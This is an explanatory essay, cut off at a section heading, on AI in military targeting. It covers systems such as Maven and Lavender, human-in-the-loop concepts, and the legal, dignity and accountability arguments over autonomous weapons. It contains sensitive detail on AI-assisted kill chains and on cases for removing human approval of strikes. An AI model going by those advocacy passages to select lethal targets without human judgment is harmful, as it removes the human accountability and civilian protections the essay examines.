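# Human judgment and AI in military targeting: strategic and humanitarian value

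## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding whether and how to attack it, and checking the result. Armed forces follow a set sequence called the targeting cycle, in which intelligence analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and commanders each have a part. Until recently, people did most of this work by hand. Over the past decade, several armed forces have started using artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, to search images, propose targets and match weapons to them.

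Three systems come up often in the debate. Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and lets a user order strikes on them. Israel's Gospel reportedly proposes buildings and other structures for attack. Israel's Lavender reportedly rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

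### One target, from objective to assessment

Suppose an enemy army keeps a mobile missile launcher in a warehouse on the edge of a town. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the targeting cycle into six phases, and a strike on the launcher has to go through all of them.

The cycle starts before anyone has seen the launcher, when political leaders approve broad categories of target and the commander states the campaign's aim. If the aim is to stop missile attacks on a port, forces would look for launchers but perhaps not the town's power station. Commanders also decide who may approve which strikes, and they begin a no-strike list of places that forces must not attack for legal or policy reasons. People still do all of this. Software can simulate how an enemy might respond to a plan, but Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*,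 found few details of armed forces using AI at this strategic level.

Then someone has to find the launcher. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more than the available analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models now do the first search and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to a trade-press account, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

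A yellow box marks a prediction. The software predicts what a vehicle is from data such as its shape, size and heat, but what looks like a launcher may be a crane. Before an attack, NATO asks for positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that an object with a known function and location is a valid military objective. Function is usually harder to establish than location. A satellite can locate a warehouse to within a few metres, but finding out whether a launcher is still inside this week takes other evidence, such as radio intercepts, radar and reports from people nearby. Analysts used to collect this evidence from separate systems, sometimes as paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon programme that produced Maven, said his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024, US Central Command's version of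 Maven drew on 179 data sources. Analysts are still responsible for checking the models' labels.

Identifying a person relies much more on inference than identifying an object. An analyst can compare a suspected launcher with photographs of launchers, but membership of an armed group often isn't visible. The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme reportedly used records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to score people by how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of a terrorist courier, as Nadibaidze and colleagues recount.

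The launcher is now a nomination, a proposed target that a person or a machine has put forward for review. Under the NATO procedure intelligence staff check the quality of the evidence, a legal adviser reviews the target, and a board under the commander or a delegate decides whether to validate it. Three rules from the law of armed conflict govern the review:

- Distinction: forces may attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. They may attack the launcher, but not the baker who sells bread to its crew.
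- Proportionality: the expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Bringing down a full apartment block to destroy one empty launcher would almost certainly break this rule.
- Precautions: forces must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. If the warehouse workers go home at six and the launcher will still be there at eight, the attackers should wait.

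Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection for as long as they do so, but allies interpret this exception differently. They also disagree about what to presume when a target's status is in doubt. Under the NATO text, a normally civilian object, such as a warehouse, is presumed not to contribute to military action if there is doubt. The United States entered a formal reservation because, in its view, customary law contains no such presumption, and a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. Software that estimates a 70 percent chance that a launcher is in the warehouse does not resolve this disagreement. Nadibaidze and colleagues list helping to assess whether a target is lawful among the possible military uses of AI. Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities for Maven, which the company does not claim is complete, does not include it.

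The next step is to estimate civilian harm. NATO uses the American method, in which certified analysts start from the target's surroundings and then vary the weapon, method and hour of attack to reduce the expected damage. This step relied on computer models well before the current wave of AI. Newer software can add current information about where people are, if that information exists. Many forces compare the estimate with a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or may not go ahead. If the threshold is five and the estimate is four, the strike needs no higher approval, but under NATO's approach the commander must still judge whether four deaths are excessive for one launcher. NATO describes the method as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

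Before approval, staff also pick a weapon. They used to compare aircraft, munitions and flight times across several systems, but Maven now ranks the available options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official said the system "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow with options for a commander. The commander, or an officer with authority delegated by the commander, then approves or rejects the strike. Planners may have days or weeks to do all this for a fixed target. For a launcher that has just left its warehouse, they use what NATO calls dynamic targeting, which fits the same checks into the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and often into much less time.

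A Maven user can send the strike order from the screen that showed the yellow box, but the duty to check the target continues after the order is sent. If the aircrew see that the warehouse holds only grain, or that a crowd has gathered beside it, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage, record the civilian harm and recommend either striking again or removing the launcher from the target list. Maven lets its users watch the effects through drone and satellite feeds. Those feeds can show a collapsed roof, but the staff need other evidence to learn how many people were under it and whether the attacks on the port have stopped.

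AI is therefore used most in detection, data fusion and matching weapons to targets, and least in setting objectives and weighing civilian deaths against military gain. Its influence is still considerable, because staff and their software select what a commander sees before the commander is asked to approve a strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work.

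Armed forces most often report gains in tempo, the rate at which they make and carry out targeting decisions. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with roughly 20 people and matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. That assessment compares the efficiency of an exercise with that of a war, and it does not establish that the 20 people made as few mistakes. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the US agency that then ran Maven's image analysis has said the system can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each recommendation, and spending an hour on each would require 1,000 reviewers.

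NATO planners want the same speed. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, a paper from the alliance-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre, argues that the existing process cannot handle hundreds of targets a day and that a digital one could raise capacity more than tenfold without more staff. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, is developing a targeting framework with AI modules because it believes manual work cannot keep pace with drone swarms and missile salvos.

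### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Maven, Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when programmers wrote long decision trees by hand. Machine learning replaced many of those handwritten rules with patterns that the software extracts from data, which makes the software more adaptable but its errors harder to trace. Some systems only organise information, while others predict or recommend a course of action, and Maven does all three.

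Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a drone that circles over a valley and dives on the first enemy radar it detects. The person who launched it chose the valley, the hour and the type of target, but not the specific radar.

Governments and researchers often describe the human role in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop supervises a machine that acts unless stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) uses these terms to explain Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and adds "out of the loop" for weapons that need no supervision. A "fire and forget" guided missile, the example given in the *Defense Primer* (2023), steers itself but still counts as in the loop because a person selected its target.

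The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban autonomous weapons. Human judgment here means a person's assessment of what matters in a case and whether force is justified, so pressing the approval button is not enough. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

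These categories describe how software is used, so the same software can move from one category to another without a change to its code. When an analyst uses the model that recognised the launcher to count vehicles at a depot, with no attack in view, the model is an intelligence tool. When it nominates targets to an officer who must approve each strike, it is decision support with a human in the loop. If it is connected to a battery that fires after ten seconds unless the officer objects, the officer is on the loop. If it is installed in a drone that loses its radio link and then chooses its own target, it is part of an autonomous weapon.

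Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied the large language model (software that answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language) inside Maven. It accepted that use, but its terms barred the Pentagon from using the model for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that the company permit "any lawful use", Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. CSIS reports that the company went to court, with mixed results so far.

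A system can also cross the line in practice while its label stays the same. An officer who approves every nomination after a few seconds' glance is formally in the loop. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that such an officer may become a rubber stamp, and that being in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that regulators treat the targeting software itself as a weapon system, because it fuses the data and selects the targets whatever device delivers the explosive. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues instead for keeping the directive's existing categories and defining them more clearly, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

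Some supporters of autonomous weapons criticise the idea of the loop itself. One objection, published on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, is that the word suggests continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. On this view, the judgment that counts is the one a person exercises before releasing the weapon. The objection is fair for shells but weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, because the facts the person relied on can change during the search.

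Even a person with time and authority can misuse a machine's advice by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer bombs the crane because the system marked it with a yellow box. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An officer with this fault might let the launcher go because a computer found it.

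Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, a force has to slow the AI, add people, or decide which checks it can do without. Which steps, from choosing an objective to counting the dead, need a person, and what do the force and the civilians near its targets gain or lose when a step has none?

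## The case for letting machines decide more

Advocates of giving machines more authority usually begin with attacks in which a human decision would come too late or could not reach the weapon. They add that modern wars produce more targets than military staff can review, and that enemies may not review theirs at all. Some also argue on moral grounds that a machine, which feels no fear or anger, might kill fewer civilians than a soldier would. Advocates would still leave people in charge of a war's aims and of where a weapon may operate, but they oppose requiring a person to approve every attack.

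### Missiles and jammed drones

Missile defence is the oldest of these cases. An anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a warship, flying at 700 metres a second, will hit in under 30 seconds. In that time the crew has to detect the missile, classify it and destroy it at a safe distance. POST, the science office of the UK Parliament, reports that automatic air defence systems react faster than a human operator can, and that forces have used them for more than 20 years. It cites an estimate that 89 countries use them. One example is the Phalanx, a naval gun that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile on its own.

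An officer still makes a decision, but in advance, by switching the gun to automatic when an attack is likely. This works fairly well at sea, where an object approaching a warship that fast is almost certainly a weapon. Automatic fire is harder to justify on land. POST also describes fixed guns that can aim and fire automatically at approaching people or vehicles, which Israel uses on its border and South Korea has tried out. Somebody walking towards a fence is much slower than a missile and may be a civilian, such as a shepherd. How many attacks on land require a response within seconds is a factual question, and it cannot be answered by looking at missile defence.

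In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones over a radio link, watching the video feed and sending commands. A jammer can drown out both signals just as a drone nears its target. The drone can then crash, turn back or finish the attack without the pilot. AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

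Developers can hand more or less of the decision to software. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot picks a truck on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact. The pilot has chosen the target, so this resembles a fire-and-forget missile. The Saker Scout, a drone from the Lviv company Twist Robotics, is an autonomous weapon because it also chooses the target. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported in May 2026 that the drone uses computer vision to look for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, and strikes what it finds.

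Jamming is a good argument for terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself through the last seconds of its dive. A pilot who has already identified the target gives up only the chance to call off the dive in those seconds. Jamming is a weaker argument for letting a drone search for targets after it loses its link, because the drone then has to make an identification that no person has made. Forces also have alternatives, such as controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming but limits the drone's range.

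The value of terminal guidance depends on how much it raises the share of drones that hit their pilots' chosen targets despite jamming. The Financial Times and Semafor report that drones with this software are used in combat, but neither gives hit rates with and without it, so their reports don't show how much it helps. Any such figures would also need a date, because both sides keep changing their jammers and drones.

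Even an excellent hit rate would leave open the more important question of whether the weapon was aiming at lawful targets. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO country. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones were sent to attack a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because jamming had confused them. If that is right, the guidance accurately steered the drones in their final seconds, but to a target in the wrong country.

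Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose guidance doubles the hits from 30 to 60 per 100 launches, and one in ten of the vehicles that the drones attack is civilian. The force now destroys 54 military vehicles where it used to destroy 27, and six civilian vehicles where it used to destroy three. The developer could truthfully advertise twice the hit rate. (The drones that miss also come down somewhere, which is a point in the software's favour.)

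### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The argument from volume applies more to decision support than to autonomous weapons. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to figures that Al-Monitor collected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so it is a reasonable inference, but unconfirmed, that Maven contributed to that pace.

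The best-known figure on manpower comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and 20 people, demonstrated an ability to match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps built its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

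The claim is impressive but hard to check. Many of the people interviewed had built or used the system, and Probasco quotes them without naming them. She also explains that details of how Maven works in operations are not appropriate to publish, so outsiders cannot see what measure was used to judge the two cells equal. The comparison also relied on practice targets, which have no people living nearby.

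The kind of work Maven saved matters more for this argument than exactly how much it saved. According to Probasco, Maven spared the corps a great deal of searching and paperwork, while the chain of command still approved each strike. This is good evidence for giving machines more of the work, but much weaker evidence for letting them make the decision.

Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. At that pace the reviewers become the delay, and a commander who wants to go faster will be tempted to remove them. But a commander could also assign some of the people freed by the software to checking. During one stretch of Maven's development, soldiers were watching an algorithm closely enough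 to notice that it performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

### Rivals with fewer rules

In January 2026 the US Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, made speed official policy. It issued three memoranda on 9 January, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight. One of the memoranda, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), aims to accelerate American dominance in military AI. It calls the change a "race" and says that the US must build on its lead to make its forces "more lethal and efficient", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth wrote that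 an "AI-first warfighting force" must rethink its procedures and tactics rather than just add AI to existing ones, as quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals.

An AI-first force in this sense could still have an officer approve every strike. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) nevertheless treats the department's break with Anthropic on 27 February as a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The break alone is weaker evidence than that, because a department can refuse to let a supplier set its rules without having decided to do what the supplier forbade. Planned spending is consistent with the concern, however. The US budget for 2027 sets aside $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?* ("Robots with morals?"), a Bulgarian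 account of reporting by the Guardian. That total includes drones with human pilots. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, says in the same account that the US has no military doctrine for autonomous formations.

Some British officials want human involvement in choosing targets to be optional, the Financial Times reported in May 2026. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to take the human out "when required", because "our adversaries won't care". He said this was consistent with government policy.

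He may have been right, because the policy is less strict than its reputation suggests. Britain's 2022 document requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It does not explicitly require a person to pick each target, and an officer who sets a drone's search area, hours and target types could arguably count as involved. The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from 2024, said that Britain had no intention of developing weapons without such involvement. Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, has since told Parliament much the same, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He said that human responsibility must remain, and Britain has joined work at the United Nations on an instrument for these weapons. The option Carns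 described has not become declared policy.

The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, and £1.8 billion to a Digital Targeting Web that will connect sensors, decision-makers, and weapons. It says Ukraine has demonstrated AI's "greater accuracy, lethality, and cheaper capabilities", but gives no figures alongside the claim.

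A state that adds a safeguard to its own system may become slower than its enemy. A witness before a UK Parliament committee compared this problem to finance, where a one-millisecond delay can reportedly cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A regulator can impose the same delay on every trader, but nobody can do that to states at war. A treaty might bind both sides, though Arkin doubts that states could enforce one and cites the failure of Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow.

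Evidence is growing that rivals field such weapons. Russia reportedly uses Lancet drones with advanced computer vision against Ukrainian targets, although the Financial Times notes that the degree of human involvement is unclear. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). That case supports Carns's claim about adversaries, but it doesn't support the idea that autonomous weapons spare civilians.

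The other factual premise is that human approval takes long enough to matter. That may be true when two drone swarms meet. But when the target is a missile launcher that will sit in its warehouse until tomorrow, an hour's review makes almost no difference, whatever rules the enemy follows. An enemy's disregard for civilians also does not release a state from its own legal duty of distinction.

### Arkin's argument

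Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a 2013 essay on work that the US Army partly funded, he calls the record of human soldiers dismal. Training and law have not stopped soldiers from committing atrocities, which they do because they want revenge for dead friends, because leaders are weak or orders unclear, or because someone wants a high body count.

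Arkin's first reason for hope is that a robot does not need to protect itself. When a car drives towards a checkpoint without slowing down, a soldier may fire before knowing whether the driver is a bomber or a confused father, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can let the car come right up to it, and if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin wants such robots to follow a rule of "first-do-no-harm" and to take on risk for the sake of civilians.

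Arkin also argues that designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud judgment, and that machines need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs. He gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes, and software that combines information from many sources before they fire. He adds that a robot in a mixed unit could record what its human colleagues do, which might make them behave better.

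The argument about self-preservation is persuasive, but it supports unmanned weapons in general, including those controlled by people. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent is also out of danger and can wait just as long before deciding whether to fire. Experience with such pilots is mixed. Arkin notes that abuses with Predator and Reaper drones occurred with a human operator directly in charge, and he cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. So physical safety is not enough to make people careful. To justify autonomy, Arkin needs his other arguments, above all the claim that a machine will identify targets more accurately than a calm person at a screen, which only tests can settle.

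Robots, like people, can wait only so long before deciding whether to fire. A drone may have only ten minutes of battery left. More importantly, somebody sets the level of certainty at which the weapon fires, and a commander whose port is under missile attack may set it low. A machine that feels no anger will still carry out an angry commander's instructions unless its designers enable it to refuse. Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to allow refusals among the objections to his view, and says he has answered them elsewhere.

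He is more cautious than many people who cite him. His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation, and he described the work as baby steps. He thought that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily". The problems he left unsolved included recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded or those surrendering. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but opposed an outright ban as premature. Later, in *Counterpoint*, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and proposed limiting the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone.

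Even some opponents accept part of his argument. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks autonomous targeting is wrong, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for it in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has moved further. In 2014 he chaired a commission that judged it impossible to program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He writes in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, that generative AI has changed his mind. According to Vesti.bg, he now believes that AI can weigh whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians will die, with people on the loop. This too is a factual claim, and it is uncertain because a model that can discuss proportionality fluently may still misjudge who is inside a building.

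### The humanitarian premise

Arkin's conclusion requires only that a robot do better than the soldiers it would replace, not that it be perfect. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 50 of 1,000 engagements and a machine would do so in 30. A rule that soldiers must decide then leads to 20 more wrongful attacks, and the people who wrote the rule are responsible for them. Arkin suggests that there might even be a moral imperative to use the machine. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided bombs, though the group opposes autonomous weapons.

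The comparison is clever but incomplete, because an autonomous weapon also selects its target, which a person does for a guided bomb. Decision-support systems raise a similar hope. In Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), Khyati Singh describes the promise of a "cleaner" battlefield, with faster, more accurate targeting and less harm to civilians, but she disputes that current arrangements deliver it.

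The arithmetic holds only if the machine errs less than a person under the same conditions, including smoke, rubble and an enemy trying to fool it. The machine must also do better alone than a person working with it, which is the real alternative in most modern forces. If an officer reviewing the machine's choices would stop ten of its 30 wrongful attacks and let the sound ones proceed, removing the officer would let ten more wrongful attacks go ahead. If the officer approves everything, or overrules the machine mainly when it is right, Arkin's case gets stronger.

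For a lower error rate to reduce wrongful attacks, the total number of attacks must also not rise much. If a machine errs in 3 percent of attacks where soldiers err in 5 percent, but makes 3,000 attacks possible instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 50 to 90. Advocates who promise both restraint and more attacks seldom make this calculation. The extra attacks might save lives elsewhere by ending the war sooner, but that depends on how much strategic advantage a faster pace of attacks brings.

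One premise of this argument is the moral claim that the number of civilians wrongly killed should decide the matter. No trial can test that claim, and Sparrow rejects it. The other premises are factual, and a force could test them by counting the civilians it harmed before and after introducing a system. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the British Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. A ministry without those records cannot know whether its new machines kill fewer civilians than its soldiers did.

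## The case for a human decision on every attack

Arkin would accept an autonomous weapon if it wrongly attacked fewer civilians than soldiers do. Many of his opponents would still reject it because they think a low error rate does not determine who should make the decision. Some argue that the law of armed conflict reserves certain judgments for people. Others argue that a machine's choice to kill a person violates that person's dignity, or that it leaves nobody answerable for the death. Campaigners often fail to distinguish these arguments, although the arguments support different rules. Critics of decision-support systems add that even an officer who approves every strike can have little influence over the decisions.

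### The legal argument

The argument from law has three premises:

- The duties fall on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations (UN) group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, likewise places obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".
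- Proportionality calls for an evaluation in context. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage changes. Destroying a missile launcher matters a great deal while the enemy has missiles and much less once they have run out, so the same four expected deaths might be lawful on Monday and excessive on Thursday.
- Nobody can evaluate an attack without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit, where and when.

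If an autonomous weapon decides those things after launch, no person has made the evaluation that the law requires, so a person must judge each attack.

Several governments accept that people must exercise judgment but deny that they must do so at the moment of attack. At the expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a system's operation. Its delegate used the example of air defence, saying that a person could not intervene meaningfully when missiles arrive within seconds, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. Israel's delegate listed system design, operating limits, mission planning and activation as points at which people can exercise judgment.

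The United States has long held a similar view. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, it wrote that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and its Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike. It also argues that existing law is sufficient. It says a commander who releases a weapon without being able to foresee its effects already breaks the law, and a new treaty would only add limits on lawful weapons.

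The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, concedes part of this. Its delegate told the September session that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. It does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Whether they can depends on how much may change between activation and impact.

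The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to move soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that time. If it goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes, the weapon kills civilians even though the judgment behind the attack was correct when it was made. A tank's status does not change in this way, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

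The legal argument therefore supports limits on autonomous weapons better than it supports approval of every strike. Suppose an officer sends a drone into an empty desert valley for 20 minutes to destroy up to two radars. She can foresee the effects fairly well, although she doesn't know which radars it will find. She can't do that if she sends it to spend a week searching a city for vehicles that might be carrying fighters. The law, as the ICRC reads it, can allow the desert mission and forbid the one in the city.

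The phrase "every attack" is ambiguous. If a drone selects and destroys two radars on one mission, a government could count two attacks or one. A government that counts missions can truthfully say that a person decided on every attack, even though no person chose either radar.

The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about whether legality is enough in February 2026, when the company refused the department's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a contractor should not restrict the armed forces' lawful use of a product. A government does answer to voters and courts in a way that a supplier does not, but "any lawful use" gives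 little protection where governments disagree about what the law requires. Amodei's objection was also practical and would weaken as models improved, whereas the objection from dignity would remain even if the models never made a mistake.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, made this argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He called on states to suspend the development and use of what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on rules. His moral argument was that killing a person can be justified only if somebody has considered that person's life and found sufficient reason to end it, which requires understanding what it is to live and to die. A machine can match a shape or a pattern of movement to a target profile, but it has no such understanding. When it selects a person, nobody has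 considered that person's life, and a human being is treated as an object to clear away.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, made a similar argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has made an informed and considered decision that it is justified. He draws on the law of fair trials. Convicting defendants by software would wrong them even if the verdicts were accurate, because a defendant is entitled to a judge who can recognise when a rule does not fit the case. Asaro thinks a person facing death is entitled to at least the same human judgment.

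The obvious objection is that people in war rarely receive this kind of consideration. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and may never learn who was there. A soldier can understand what a life is and still shoot a prisoner out of hatred, and that prisoner might have preferred to face a machine. The objection is strongest when machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. In the earlier example, where soldiers make 20 more wrongful attacks than a machine would, someone who insists on soldiers for the sake of dignity is asking the victims of those attacks to accept their deaths because a human made the decision.

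Defenders can answer that the gunner and the murderer could have considered their victims, and that we blame them when they don't. If a machine selects the victims, nobody is in a position to consider them. Defenders can add that most people would reject some practices, such as torturing prisoners, even if they reduced the total number of deaths. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, similarly looks for the wrong in a failure to respect the enemy's humanity.

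This answer shows that the number of deaths may not be the only thing that matters. It doesn't show that dignity outweighs 20 wrongful attacks, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that. The argument is also strong against a drone that targets individuals but has almost no force against one that destroys an unmanned radar, so it supports a ban on anti-personnel weapons better than a rule about every attack. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. Most states accepted that definition decades ago, although the United States and Russia did not join the treaty.

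Respecting dignity also requires more of a reviewer than many supporters of human control acknowledge. An officer who approves a name after a few seconds has not considered a life in Heyns's sense. If the victim is owed that consideration, a rushed human approval may fail to provide it, just as an autonomous weapon does.

### Someone to answer for it

Sparrow's earlier paper *Killer Robots* (2007) argues by elimination. His premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous drone that learns from experience destroys an ambulance. The programmers could not have predicted this choice, and they may have warned that the drone would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander ordered the mission but did not pick the ambulance, and the more the drone decides for itself, the less its decisions can be attributed to her.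 Nobody can punish the drone in any way that would matter to it. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

The best objection is that people are often responsible for risks they chose to take, even when they didn't choose the result. An officer who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it misidentifies one vehicle in 50 is answerable for that decision. States can build the same principle into their rules. The expert group's December 2025 draft affirmed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and called for a responsible chain of human command and for internal investigations when something may have gone wrong.

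Sparrow's defenders can reply that it is harder to blame an officer fairly than to name her as responsible. If nothing in the tests suggested that the drone would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, she could not have known about the risk. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Punishing the officer would make her a scapegoat, but if the army doesn't punish her, nobody is held responsible for the attack on the ambulance.

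How often this would happen depends on the weapon. If a force has tested a system thoroughly, knows its error rate and confines it to a small area, most failures will be of a kind the commander accepted. The gap is wider for a system that changes its behaviour in use, which is why the December draft asked states to ensure that such a system could not significantly modify its mission limits through real-time learning. The gap also exists in wars fought entirely by people, because criminal law generally does not punish pilots for honest mistakes. Human approval closes the gap only if the approving officer knows enough to be fairly blamed, and critics of decision support doubt that this is usually the case.

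### When approval comes too late

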